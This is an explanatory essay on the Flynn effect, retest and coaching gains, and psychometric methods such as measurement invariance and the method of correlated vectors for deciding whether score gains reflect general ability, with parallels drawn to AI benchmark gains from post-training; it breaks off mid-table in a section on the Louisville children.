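# The Flynn effect and test coaching as precedents for AI benchmark gains

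## The general factor, rising IQ scores and AI benchmarks

The Flynn effect is the rise in average intelligence test scores from one generation to the next. Scores rose by about three IQ points a decade for most of the twentieth century, and researchers have found the effect in some thirty countries. One person's score can rise much faster with coaching or from retaking the same test. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s over how much of these gains comes from greater general mental ability and how much from skill at particular tests. A similar question now arises for AI. Developers score their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and new training methods keep raising the scores, but it is harder to tell whether the models have become more capable in general.

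### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be above average at arithmetic and at copying designs with coloured blocks, although these tasks have little obviously in common. When a large group takes a set of tests, the correlations between pairs of tests tend to be all positive, though well below 1 (Neisser, 1997, *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests*). Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

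In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single common factor, which he named g for "general factor", accounts for the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. The method behind g, factor analysis, looks for a small number of latent variables (quantities inferred from several scores rather than observed directly) that would reproduce the table of correlations. In human data the largest single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to AI models. Krakauer also cites work in which separately built sets of tests yielded g factors that correlated above 0.95, which suggests that g is not a quirk of one set.

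A test's g loading measures how strongly it depends on g. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (2007), the political scientist James Flynn compares this to cooking. A talented chef will outdo the average person by more at making a soufflé than at scrambling eggs, so the soufflé is the better test of a cook. Researchers have traditionally treated Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a series of abstract shapes, as the standard example of a test with a high g loading, though some later researchers rank tests of this sort lower.

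g is a statistical summary, but researchers disagree about whether it is also a cause. Spearman thought it was, and described it as a kind of mental energy. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, its best-known later defender, looked for it in the speed or efficiency of the brain. Other theories explain the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different tests to correlate positively, without any such cause. In sampling theory, each test draws on many small mental elements, and any two tests correlate because they share some of them. Process overlap theory makes a similar claim about a smaller number of mental processes that many tests require. In mutualism, abilities that start out separate help one another grow during childhood. In these theories, g is like a price index, which summarizes many prices without setting any of them. "A rise in g" can therefore mean only that the part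 of performance common to the tests has gone up, whatever the mechanism.

### The discovery of rising scores

An IQ score measures how well a person did compared with others of the same age. The publisher of a new test gives it to a representative sample and sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. For each new edition, the publisher resets the average to 100 using a new sample, which makes a rise in performance from one sample to the next easy to miss. Some researchers noticed such a rise before and after the Second World War, but they mostly put it down to sampling error or other artefacts.

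Flynn recounts in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that he discovered the rise in IQ scores by accident, while reading the manuals of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, the standard American IQ tests, to see how well they agreed with the armed forces' tests. Each manual had a table for people who had taken both the new edition and an older one, and without exception they had scored higher on the older one. Children who averaged 100 on the 1972 norms of the Wechsler test for children averaged 108 on the 1947–48 norms. Because these were the same children, the difference had to come from the samples used to set the norms, which meant that Americans had gained 8 points in about 25 years.

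The *Harvard Educational Review* found this evidence too fragmentary. Flynn then collected every study he could find in which the same people had taken two or more of these tests, and published the results in 1984. With some later additions, the collection covered 73 studies and 7,500 people aged 2 to 48. The estimated gain for white Americans between 1932 and 1978 was 14 IQ points, or about 0.3 points a year.

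Jensen objected that the samples might be unrepresentative, that the tests had changed between editions, and that children might simply be reaching their adult level earlier. Both he and Flynn also expected no gain on tests like Raven's, which depend little on what schools teach. To meet Jensen's objections, Flynn asked for data from every country with military mental testing, where nearly all young men take the same test at the same age. The resulting 1987 paper covered 14 nations and showed the largest gains on Raven's and similar tests, contrary to what both men had expected. Dutch conscripts, who took the same set of Raven's problems from 1952 to 1982, gained 21 points over that period.

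These papers used the two methods on which most later work relies. The first is to give the same people an old and a new test. Neisser cites a group of adults who averaged 103.8 on the revised Wechsler adult test and 111.3 on its predecessor, which implies a rise of 7.5 points in the 25 years between the two sets of norms. The second is to give the same test to successive generations, as the Dutch army did. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, point out that differences between two editions can come from quirks of measurement, and that a comparison of generations can go wrong if recruitment to the study changes over the years. They applied both methods to one sample of 1,187 children from Louisville, Kentucky, whom researchers had tested between 1957 and 1999 on three editions of the Wechsler test. Both methods showed a Flynn effect, but the gains were larger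 on the mostly non-verbal half of the test when they compared editions, and modestly larger on the other half when they compared birth cohorts. The evidence for an overall rise is therefore stronger than the evidence about which abilities rose most.

### How large the gains are, and where they stopped

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) gives the broadest estimate, pooling 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people in total, from 1909 to 2013. Scores on full IQ tests rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade. The gain was 4.1 points on tests of fluid ability, which require reasoning but little prior knowledge, and 2.1 on tests of crystallized ability, which require learned knowledge, such as vocabulary. Poorer countries show the effect too. *IQ on the Rise* documents it among children in rural Kenya between 1984 and 1998, again with the biggest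 gains on Raven's matrices.

Pietschnig and Voracek found that IQ scores rose very fast between the world wars and slowly during the Second World War, and that the rate of gain declined from the 1970s or 1980s onwards. Between 1987 and 2011, crystallized ability rose by only 0.04 IQ points a year.

Scores have since fallen in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries and a later synthesis that counted 13 countries worldwide. Conscript data from Denmark, Finland and Norway all show a rise followed by stagnation or decline, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026). Part of the Norwegian decline may come from the tests themselves. Scores fell in arithmetic and vocabulary, and the Nordic review cites researchers who blame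 calculators and outdated word lists. If they are right, a fall in scores can be as specific to the test as a rise. US scores kept rising at their old pace for longer, at least according to figures Flynn gave Scientific American for *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* in the 2010s.

### Flynn's puzzle

Taken at face value, gains of this size have absurd implications. At 0.3 points a year, American children in 1932 would have averaged about 80 on the 1997 norms. With a standard deviation of 15, nearly a quarter of them would have scored below 70, the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Neisser also calculates that, on the 1932 norms, a quarter of children in 1997 would count as "very superior", a label that fitted about 2% of children in 1932.

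Flynn himself used everyday examples to question whether the IQ gains were gains in intelligence. British results on Raven's, sorted by year of birth, put 90% of people born in 1877 below an IQ of 75 on the norms for people born in 1967. He conceded that this overstates the gap, since the oldest group took the test at 65 and performance on Raven's declines with age, but he doubted that any fair correction would bring the figure below 70%. Jensen had written that a person with an IQ of 75 may be a keen baseball fan and still be vague about the rules. If the gains were gains in intelligence, 70% of late Victorians would have had similar trouble following cricket, which Flynn found implausible. Similarly, a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 was brighter than three-quarters of her senior pupils in 1952, but by 1982 three-quarters of the pupils should have been brighter than she was. Flynn did not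 believe that Dutch teachers had experienced such a change. School results did not match the IQ gains either. American scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a college admission test, fell during the last two decades of the period in which IQ scores rose by 14 points. Other scholars later disputed that decline, but none of them found an improvement close to the IQ gains.

Flynn at first concluded that the tests measure only a minor kind of abstract problem-solving. By 2007 he had a fuller explanation, which he illustrated with the question of what dogs and rabbits have in common. He suggests that a boy in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a boy today says that both are mammals. The Wechsler Similarities subtest gives full marks for the second answer and none for the first. American children gained 24 points on that subtest over 55 years, compared with about 3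 on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information. On this view, people learned to sort the world into abstract categories and to apply logic to things they cannot see or handle. This change in how people think is real and useful, but much narrower than a rise in everything the tests have in common.

The cricket argument rules out the whole gain being in general intelligence, but it can't show that none of it was. If a population gained five points in general ability and ten in its readiness to classify things, its great-grandparents would still have been able to follow cricket. Finding how much of the gain was general requires a closer look at the scores.

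### Retests and coaching

Human scores also rise when people retake a test or are coached for it, and the cause of these gains is clear. The retest effect is the rise in a person's score from having taken the same or a similar test before. Neisser puts it at 5 or 6 IQ points for children who take the same test twice. Coaching is instruction or practice aimed at raising scores on a particular test. It may consist of worked examples, drills on old questions, or advice on when to guess.

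Few people would say that a child who scores five points higher on an IQ test retaken after a month has become more intelligent. Retests are therefore the clearest everyday example of a test-specific gain, the part of a score gain that a rise in the shared latent ability does not explain. Researchers can also study retest gains experimentally by coaching one group but not another and then testing both on something new, which they cannot do with gains between generations.

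Neisser thinks the Flynn effect is not simply a retest effect, with whole populations growing used to tests. Repeating an identical test adds 5 or 6 points, which "seems to set an upper limit" on what familiarity can do, and the gains between generations are several times larger. That limit is less firm than he suggests, because one repeat sitting provides little practice and bears little resemblance to months of coaching or a childhood full of puzzles and multiple-choice papers. Still, familiarity would need to have a much larger effect than a single retest suggests to explain the 21-point gain in the Netherlands.

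### Benchmarks and post-training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, GSM8K has word problems in school mathematics, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. The score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Unlike an IQ score, it isn't scaled to a norm group with an average fixed at 100, so progress is visible until the best models come close to full marks. The benchmark then no longer separates them, and developers move on to a harder one. According to Krakauer, this takes months in AI and decades in human testing.

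Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in two broad phases. In the first, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The second, post-training, covers everything after that. Some post-training teaches the model to follow instructions. Another form, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, has produced much of the models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result against the known solution or by running the code, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

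At first glance, AI benchmark gains look a lot like the effects of coaching. The training tasks often have the same form as the benchmark tasks, and developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch. Krakauer notes that laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that he says human testing lacks. He may be understating the role of coaching in human testing, since an industry prepares teenagers for college admission tests. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that a benchmark measures skill, and that a developer can raise a model's skill with enough training data without improving its general power of reasoning. However, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, and factor analyses of their scores yield a general capability factor. This is the counterpart of g, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks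 as the tests.

A gain can be real even if it came from training. Flynn made this argument about schooling. He wrote that if schools only drilled children on matrix puzzles, gains on Raven's would not be evidence about g. But if schools improved the general problem-solving that all the tests draw on, he argued, g would have risen, and it would be odd to discount the rise because it was taught. The same applies to a model that trains on mathematics and gets better at planning a chemistry experiment.

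Suppose a laboratory introduces a new training method and its model's score on a mathematics benchmark jumps by 20 points. If a general capability has risen, scores should also rise on law questions, translation and other tasks that depend on the shared factor, and rise most where the loadings are highest. If only skill at the tested tasks has improved, the gain should be limited to mathematics, or even to mathematics problems in that one format. Real cases will often combine some transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that the model never practised, with some gain specific to the practised tasks, so the practical question is how much there is of each. Psychologists approach this question for human scores by testing for measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal latent ability have the same expected scores, and the same spread of scores, whichever group they belong to.

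## How a score gain is divided between general ability and skill at one test

Tests of measurement invariance start from an equation that splits a person's score on one test into parts:

score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

"Ability" is the latent variable that all the tests in a set share, such as g. It has no natural units, so researchers usually give it an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1 in one of the groups they compare. The intercept is then the average score of people with average ability in that group, and the loading is how many points the expected score rises for each SD of ability. The residual is whatever else affects the score, including luck, tiredness and any skill that this test requires and the others don't. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with ability. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*,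 compare the equation to an ordinary regression line. But nobody observes ability directly, so researchers have to infer it from how several tests vary together.

Now suppose that a later generation takes the same tests. The residuals cancel out over a whole generation, so if the loadings have not changed, the average gain on each test is

gain = change in intercept + loading × rise in average ability

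If only ability has risen, the first term is zero. Suppose four tests, A to D, have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If average ability rises by 0.5 SD, scores should rise by 0.40 SD on A, 0.35 on B, 0.30 on C and 0.25 on D. Dividing each gain by the test's loading gives 0.5. To judge whether a gain is general, researchers check whether the gains on different tests are proportional to their loadings in this way.

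### Four levels of invariance

The equation divides a gain correctly only if it holds in the same form for both generations. Researchers check this by fitting it to both groups at once, a method called multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They start with a model that lets most parameters differ between the groups, then require more and more of them to be equal. If a restriction makes the fit clearly worse, they conclude that the parameters it set equal actually differ.

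The loosest requirement is that the same tests measure the same factors in both groups. When this fails, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, either the tests measure something different in each group or different items measure the same thing, and the groups' scores can't be compared. Suppose children once had to reason their way through matrix puzzles, and a later generation learns the usual rules by heart. The later generation's puzzle scores might then correlate with scores on memory tests instead of reasoning tests. Their scores would be higher, but nobody could calculate a gain in reasoning from the difference.

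The next condition is that the loadings are equal, so that a one-unit rise in the latent variable means the same thing in both groups, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains. If a loading differs, the score gap between equally able people in the two groups depends on their ability. Suppose that coaching gives people a routine for Test D that works almost as well for weak students as for strong ones, so that the intercept rises by 0.75 and the loading drops from 0.5 to 0.2. At one SD below average ability, a coached person would score 1.05 SD higher than an equally able uncoached person. At one SD above average, the advantage would be only 0.45 SD. Wicherts and Dolan call this non-uniform bias. Because the advantage varies with ability, no single number describes how much the coaching helped.

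Many researchers check only that loadings are equal, which isn't enough for comparing averages. Loadings depend on how scores vary together within each group, so adding the same number of points to everyone's score on one test doesn't change them. If an army taught every recruit a trick worth ten points on its vocabulary test, the loadings would stay the same. Wicherts and Dolan cite a count of 110 invariance studies that psychology journals published in 2005. Researchers concluded that their tests were invariant in 69 of these studies, but they had ruled out differences in intercepts in only 16 of the 69.

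Leaving out the intercepts can reverse a conclusion. Wicherts and Dolan reexamined a study of whether the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, was fair to the children of immigrants. The original researchers had checked individual questions, the prediction of school grades and the equality of loadings, and reported little bias. When Wicherts and Dolan included the intercepts, they found quite severe bias.

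For both coaching and the Flynn effect, the crucial requirement is equal intercepts. If a test's intercept has risen, people of a given ability now score higher on it than such people used to, by the same amount at every level of ability. Researchers cannot tell why from the statistics. A few questions may contain words that one group knows better, or something about the testing situation may have lowered one group's scores. The groups may also differ in the specific skill the test requires. In Spain and the Netherlands, for example, researchers found a higher intercept for men than for women on the Information subtest of the Wechsler adult test, which asks about general knowledge, although the sexes did not differ significantly on the verbal factor to which it belongs.

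Wicherts and Dolan add that whether such a difference counts as bias depends on the purpose of the test. If an employer wants to measure applicants' general knowledge, a higher Information score is what it is looking for. The score becomes misleading if the employer reads it as a sign of broad verbal ability.

The strictest requirement is that the residuals have the same spread in both groups. If they don't, something other than the shared ability varies more in one group than in the other. Coaching has this effect when only some people get it. Suppose that half of the later generation, chosen without regard to ability, takes a course that raises scores on Test D by 1.5 SD, and the other half does not. The intercept rises by 0.75, just as if a course had raised everyone's score by 0.75 SD. But the residual variance on the test rises from 0.75 to 1.31, and the correlation between Tests A and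 D falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Unequal residual variances are thus a hint that a gain was uneven across people. Attributing a difference in averages to ability requires only equal loadings and intercepts, but Wicherts and Dolan count equal residual variances as part of full invariance.

### Single questions

The same reasoning applies to a single question. Differential item functioning is a difference between groups in how hard a question is for people of equal ability. In the simplest model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If coaching then makes the question easier by one unit on the model's scale, the person's chance rises to 73%, although their ability has not changed.

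To find out whether a question is easier for one group for reasons other than ability, we have to compare people of equal ability. Comparing the proportion of each group that answers correctly isn't enough, because a more able generation will do better on every question. Wicherts (2017), in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, describes two ways to make the comparison. Older methods match people on their total score, and newer ones estimate latent ability and test whether each question is equally difficult for both groups.

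Both methods work best when the gain on a few questions differs from the gain on the rest. If coaching makes every matrix puzzle in a test easier by the same amount, no single puzzle stands out, and an analysis of that test alone will attribute the whole gain to ability. Researchers can detect the extra gain only by comparing the matrix test with other kinds of test. Wicherts similarly argues that a difference between groups on Raven's need not be a difference in g, even if every question is free of differential functioning, because the test also measures something narrower.

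### When one test is out of line

Suppose that the later generation's observed gains on the four invented tests are 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 1.00.

| Test | Loading | Gain expected if ability rises 0.5 SD | Observed gain | Rise in intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The intercepts cannot all be equal across the generations, because no single rise in ability can produce all four gains. The usual remedy, called partial invariance, is to let the intercept of Test D differ between the generations and keep the other three equal. The rise in ability estimated from Tests A, B and C is then 0.5 SD, and the model attributes the remaining 0.75 SD of the gain on Test D to the test itself. The average gain over the four tests is 0.51 SD, of which 0.33 SD, or about 63%, comes from the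 rise in ability.

A failed invariance test therefore shows that ability does not explain the entire gain, but ability may still have risen. The test would also have failed if the gains had been 0, 0, 0 and 1.00, with no general improvement. Finding out how much of the gain ability explains requires estimating the rise in ability while letting the intercepts that failed the test differ between groups.

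The 63% general share depends on the mix of tests as well as on the people. Adding a second test just like D, with the same gain, would lower the share to about 51%, even though the rise in ability would be the same. Estimates of the rise in ability are therefore easier to compare across studies than percentages of the total gain.

The averages alone can't show which tests' intercepts changed, because there are four known gains but five unknowns: the rise in ability and the change in each test's intercept. Another solution that fits the averages equally well is that ability rose by 2 SD, Test D measured this correctly, and Tests A, B and C became harder, with their intercepts falling by 1.20, 1.05 and 0.90. Researchers prefer the first solution because it requires only one test's intercept to have changed.

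That is usually sensible, but it assumes that the change shared by most of the tests reflects ability. Suppose instead that schools drilled children on Tests A, B and C, producing gains of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, while scores on Test D stayed flat. The method would then estimate a 0.5 SD rise in ability and a fall of 0.25 in the intercept of Test D, even though D was the only test nobody had coached. Wicherts and Dolan say that partial invariance gives an unbiased estimate if enough of the tests really are invariant, but it is hard to know whether they are. Outside information helps, such as which tests resemble schoolwork and which have dated vocabulary.

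### Direct effects of birth year

Comparing two generations requires a dividing line between them, which is awkward when people in a study were born in every year over several decades. The MIMIC model (short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes") uses the date of birth itself. It allows birth date to affect a score by two routes. One runs through ability, and raises every test in proportion to its loading. The other is a direct effect on a single test:

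score = intercept + loading × ability + direct effect × birth date + residual

The direct effect is the average shift in the intercept per year. If the two generations in the example were 25 years apart, Test D would have a direct effect of 0.03 SD a year, and the other three tests would have none.

Giangrande and colleagues used a model of this kind on the Louisville children, who had taken different editions of the Wechsler test. The model therefore allowed both birth date and test edition to have a direct effect on each subtest. When later-born children gain more on a subtest than its loading would predict, the direct effect is positive for birth date but negative for test edition, because scores drop when a new edition resets the average. The model assumes that a subtest's loading is the same for children born early and late, so it can detect a uniform shift but would miss coaching that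 mostly helped weaker or stronger children.

Giangrande and colleagues ran the model eleven times, each time allowing direct effects on a different subtest, because a model with all of them at once would have been too complex to fit. Each direct effect is therefore relative to the other ten subtests, whose gains the model treats as gains in ability. In the four-test example, a researcher who allowed a direct effect only on Test A would estimate the rise in ability at about 0.77 SD instead of 0.5, because the large gain on Test D would now count as a gain in ability. Test A would then appear to have a direct effect of about −0.22, although its scores rose by exactly as much as the true rise in ability predicts. Giangrande and colleagues found mostly positive direct effects on the non-verbal subtests and negative ones on the verbal subtests. Some of this contrast may arise because an unusually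 large gain on some subtests makes an ordinary gain on the rest look small.

### The method of correlated vectors

An older, much simpler method is still common. Jensen developed it to study differences between ethnic groups, and other researchers have applied it to the Flynn effect. It needs only two numbers for each test, the g loading and the difference between the groups in SDs. The researcher checks that the loadings are similar in both groups, then correlates the loadings with the differences across the tests. A significant positive correlation is called a Jensen effect, and researchers who use the method take it as evidence that the difference is mainly in g.

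In the four-test example, 63% of the average gain is general, but the correlation between loadings and gains is about −0.69. A researcher who relied on that correlation would wrongly conclude that the gain had little to do with g, or was even negatively related to it. The correlation is negative because Test D has the lowest loading and by far the largest gain, and there are only four data points.

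The method can also overstate the general share of a gain. Suppose that ability rises by 0.5 SD and that a change in the time limit adds another 1.00 SD to every test, so that the gains are 1.40, 1.35, 1.30 and 1.25. The gains now correlate perfectly with the loadings, although only about a quarter of the average gain is general. A correlation measures only how closely the points follow some straight line. Under the factor model, if ability alone had risen, that line would also pass through zero, because a test with no loading on ability would show no gain. In this example, such a test would gain 1.00 SD from the change in the time limit.

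Statistical significance doesn't help much either, because the sample size in the calculation is the number of tests rather than the number of people. With four tests, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with eleven, 0.60. These thresholds are the same whether a study has a hundred people or a million.

Wicherts evaluates the method as one would a medical test: it should give a correlation near 1 when g is the only source of a difference, and near zero when it is not. He cites work showing that the method fails on both counts with whole tests, and he obtained Jensen effects when he compared one group's answers to Raven's with another group's to a personality questionnaire. Some users of the method have replied that they pool many studies and correct for sampling error and unreliable measurement. In *This (Method) Is (Not) Fine*, Wicherts (2018) maintains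 that the method is flawed when applied to single questions. Pooling would not help in the four-test example, where the correlation is misleading even though the figures contain no sampling error.

### Gains that pass the check without being general

Multi-group factor analysis does better than the method of correlated vectors because it estimates the rise in ability and tests whether the intercepts have moved. But it relies on the same proportionality, so coaching can look like a rise in ability. For example, a coaching company could study the four-test set and design a course that raises scores by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, exactly the gains that a 0.5 SD rise in ability would produce. If the course helps everyone equally, the loadings, intercepts and residual variances all test as equal, and the analysis shows a rise in ability even though the students may be no better at anything outside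 the four tests.

More data from the same tests would not fix this, because adding 0.5 to everyone's ability in the equation has exactly the same effect on every score as adding half of each test's loading to its intercept. The software attributes the gain to ability because it was required to keep the intercepts equal.

Unrelated drills would produce gains in just these proportions only by coincidence, and the more varied the tests, the less likely that is. A pass on a broad set of tests is therefore still some evidence of a gain in general ability. But preparation can also teach skills that the tests share. Suppose that all four tests are timed and multiple-choice, and that the hardest puzzles, which have the highest loadings, also reward good pacing and sensible guessing the most. Teaching these two habits could then raise scores roughly in line with the loadings, which is close enough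 to pass when samples are small.

A narrow set of tests makes the problem worse. Wicherts gives the example of three verbal tests that are fully invariant. The groups then differ in whatever the three tests share, which could be verbal ability rather than g. To draw a conclusion about g, a researcher would have to add other kinds of tests, such as working memory and spatial ability, check that these are invariant too, and show that the groups differ in the factor common to all the tests.

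The same equation applies when the test-takers are AI models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it to argue against treating benchmark scores as measurements of intelligence without checking invariance. One of their examples is MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If the overall score is a plain average over questions, a gain of 10 percentage points in law moves it as much as a gain of 58 points in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise a model's score noticeably by training it further, or fine-tuning it, on legal material. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues consider it absurd to call this an increase in general intelligence. They conclude that nobody can assume invariance between models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data.

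In that example only one subject improves, so a factor model with law and chemistry as separate tests should detect the change as a shift in the law intercept. Preparation for a whole suite of benchmarks would be harder to detect. Sühr and colleagues warn that leaked test questions and "benchmaxxing", tuning models to do well on popular benchmarks, would distort any conventionally built test unless its designers control for them. They also point out that benchmarks that correlate must share something, but that this might be only the amount of computation used in the first phase of training. If developers with larger budgets also prepare their models more thoroughly for every well-known benchmark, the shared factor will partly reflect that preparation too.

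A gain that fails the check can still matter. Giangrande and colleagues object to calling such gains "hollow", and compare them with the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury, which also does not follow g loadings closely but which nobody would dismiss. Gains that pass still need to be tested on tasks that the preparation could not have covered. In the example, a new test with a loading of 0.6 would separate the two explanations. If ability has risen by 0.5 SD, scores on the new test should rise by about 0.30 SD, but if the course taught only the four tests, they should hardly change.

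## Factor models of rising scores across generations

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied multi-group factor analysis to the Flynn effect. They reanalysed five sets of scores from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each with an earlier and a later group of test-takers. A rise in the underlying abilities could not explain the whole change in scores in any of the five sets. In four of them, however, a model with partial invariance fitted, and several of the underlying abilities had risen.

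### Dutch, Danish and Estonian scores

One of the five tests was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), which one group of Dutch adults took in 1967 and another in 1998. The later group scored 0.51 to 1.48 SD higher, depending on the subtest. On an IQ scale, that is a rise of about 8 to 22 points in 31 years.

A rise in g alone is unlikely to produce gains this uneven. If only g had risen, each subtest's gain should be proportional to its loading on g, so the subtest that gained most would need a loading 2.9 times that of the subtest that gained least. If the highest loading were 0.85, the lowest would have to be 0.29, and Wechsler subtests seldom load so weakly on g. Wicherts and colleagues used a less restrictive model, with several latent variables for groups of related subtests. In this model, verbal and non-verbal ability could rise by different amounts, and gains had to be proportional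 to loadings only within each group.

The loadings were equal in 1967 and 1998, but the intercepts differed for two verbal subtests, Similarities (saying what two things have in common) and Comprehension (answering questions about social rules and practical situations). When Wicherts and colleagues let those intercepts differ between the groups, the model fitted and still showed gains in latent ability.

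Flynn's explanation of Similarities, that later generations learned to sort the world into abstract categories, predicts a shift in that intercept because the habit helps much more on Similarities than on subtests such as Vocabulary. It explains less clearly why Comprehension shifted too, but that shift may not be unique to the Dutch data. Similarities and Comprehension were also the verbal subtests on which scores rose fastest among the Louisville children.

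Data from Danish draftees, Dutch pupils and Dutch five-year-olds gave broadly the same result as the WAIS data. A model with equal intercepts across cohorts did not fit, but a partial invariance model was possible. In the Estonian children's data, however, even the loadings differed between the two cohorts, so nobody can interpret the change in their scores as a rise or fall in a particular ability.

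In their 2004 study, Wicherts and colleagues concluded that only part of the gains came from increases in the abilities the tests are meant to measure, but gains in several of those abilities remained after they corrected for changes in the tests. Writers who think the Flynn effect has nothing to do with intelligence sometimes overstate such results. The blogger Cremieux, for example, writes in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that both the effect and its reversal tend to disappear after this kind of correction, leaving no change in intelligence.

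### An unchanged test in Norway

The Norwegian armed forces have given young men the same three tests every year since 1954. The tests cover figure matrices similar to Raven's, word similarities, and mathematical reasoning. Because the questions have not changed, a shift in an intercept cannot come from a publisher's revisions.

Young Norwegians' test scores rose until 1993 and then declined. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise came mainly from the figure matrices test and the decline mainly from the word and number tests. They fitted multi-group factor models and MIMIC models, and concluded that changes in the general factor drove neither trend.

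According to Cremieux, who quotes the paper, each test's relationship to the general factor (its loading) also changed over the years, and every model with equal intercepts fitted unacceptably badly. These two findings support a weaker conclusion than the one Nordmo and colleagues draw. Without equal loadings, the scores cannot show whether general ability rose or stayed the same. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary of the paper by a test publisher, mostly keeps to the weaker conclusion that IQs from different years are not comparable on this test, so nobody can say that the young men of 1993 were smarter than their fathers.

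Three tests are also very few for identifying which one is out of line. Suppose that each has a loading of 0.7, and that scores rise by 0.9 SD on the first, 0.4 on the second and 0.1 on the third. The implied rise in ability is 1.29 SD if we trust the first test, 0.57 if we trust the second, and 0.14 if we trust the third. No two of these estimates agree, so there is no majority to judge the tests against. If nine of eleven subtests imply about the same rise, a researcher has much better grounds for setting the other two aside.

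Outside information gives reason to distrust two of the three Norwegian tests. RiotIQ reports that Nordmo and colleagues attribute the decline in word scores to old-fashioned language in the test, and the decline in mathematics scores to schools teaching concepts more and hand calculation less. Mathematics scores are now lower than in 1957. If these explanations are right, the word and number tests became harder for people of a given ability. Words go out of date gradually, so some of this probably happened before 1993. A modest rise in general ability could then have gone unnoticed because two of the three tests were slowly getting harder.

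Bratsberg and Rogeberg analyzed the same conscript data earlier, in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Among Norwegians born between 1962 and 1991, they found the rise, turning point and decline in scores within families as well. Younger brothers' scores tended to differ from their older brothers' in the same way that their cohorts' scores differed. This rules out explanations that depend on which families had more children. The result is compatible with Nordmo and colleagues' findings, because brothers born several years apart can go through different school curricula and grow up with different words. The comparison between brothers shows that something in the environment changed the scores, but it doesn't distinguish a change in general ability from a change in three separate skills.

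### New editions of the Wechsler tests

Much of the American evidence for the Flynn effect comes from comparing successive editions of a test. In *Using Score Equating And Measurement Invariance To Examine The Flynn Effect*, Benson, Beaujean and Taub (2015) checked whether three editions of the American WAIS are similar enough for such comparisons. They took the subtests that the revised second edition shares with the third and fourth, and put the raw scores on a common scale. They then combined the samples from the three editions within 13 age groups, expressed each score relative to its age group, and tested for measurement invariance across editions.

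The third and fourth editions gave equivalent scores, but the second and third did not. Benson and colleagues found some evidence of a real increase in intelligence, but they also concluded that many published findings on the Flynn effect are in doubt, because most researchers had assumed without checking that scores were comparable. The lack of equivalence between the second and third editions is harder to interpret than the Norwegian result, because both the people and the questions had changed, and either change could have shifted an intercept.

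Giangrande and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with the children's version of the test. Scores should drop with each new edition, but on Digit Span, in which the child repeats strings of numbers, 12- and 15-year-olds scored higher on the newer editions, by 7.5 IQ points over the course of the study. They suggest that the publisher's new norms did not fully reflect the rise in scores, or that the newer versions were easier.

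### The Louisville children

The Louisville data let researchers separate the effect of birth date from that of test edition. The study tested twins at up to five ages between 7 and 15, and 87% of them took the test at two or more ages. Some children took more than one edition as they grew up. Giangrande and colleagues could therefore compare children who were born in different years but took the same edition at the same age.

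The general factor rose by an estimated 3.10 IQ points per decade of birth. It also fell by an average of 10.8 points over the two changes of edition, as one would expect if the publisher kept resetting a rising average. These estimates come from a model without direct effects on the subtests, so birth date could influence scores only through the general factor. Such a model attributes any widespread rise to general ability, whatever its source. As expected, the estimated rise is almost the same as the rise in ordinary full-scale IQ, which was 3.05 points per decade. The 3.10 points therefore measure the size of the overall rise, not how much of it was general.

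The direct effects are more informative about that. For eight of the eleven subtests, scores changed with birth date, test edition or both by a different amount than the loading predicted. The table gives the birth date results in IQ points per decade. The third column comes from a separate model of each subtest, and the last from the factor model.

| Subtest | Half of the test | Rise when modelled alone | Rise above or below what the general factor predicts |
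|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Non-verbal | 5.2 | +3.3 |
| Comprehension | Verbal | 5.0 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Picture Arrangement | Non-verbal | 4.5 | +3.2 |
| Similarities | Verbal | 3.6 | −1.1 |
| Block Design | Non-verbal | 2.7 | +1.1 (not significant after correction) |
| Information | Verbal | 2.0 (not significant after correction) | −1.9 |
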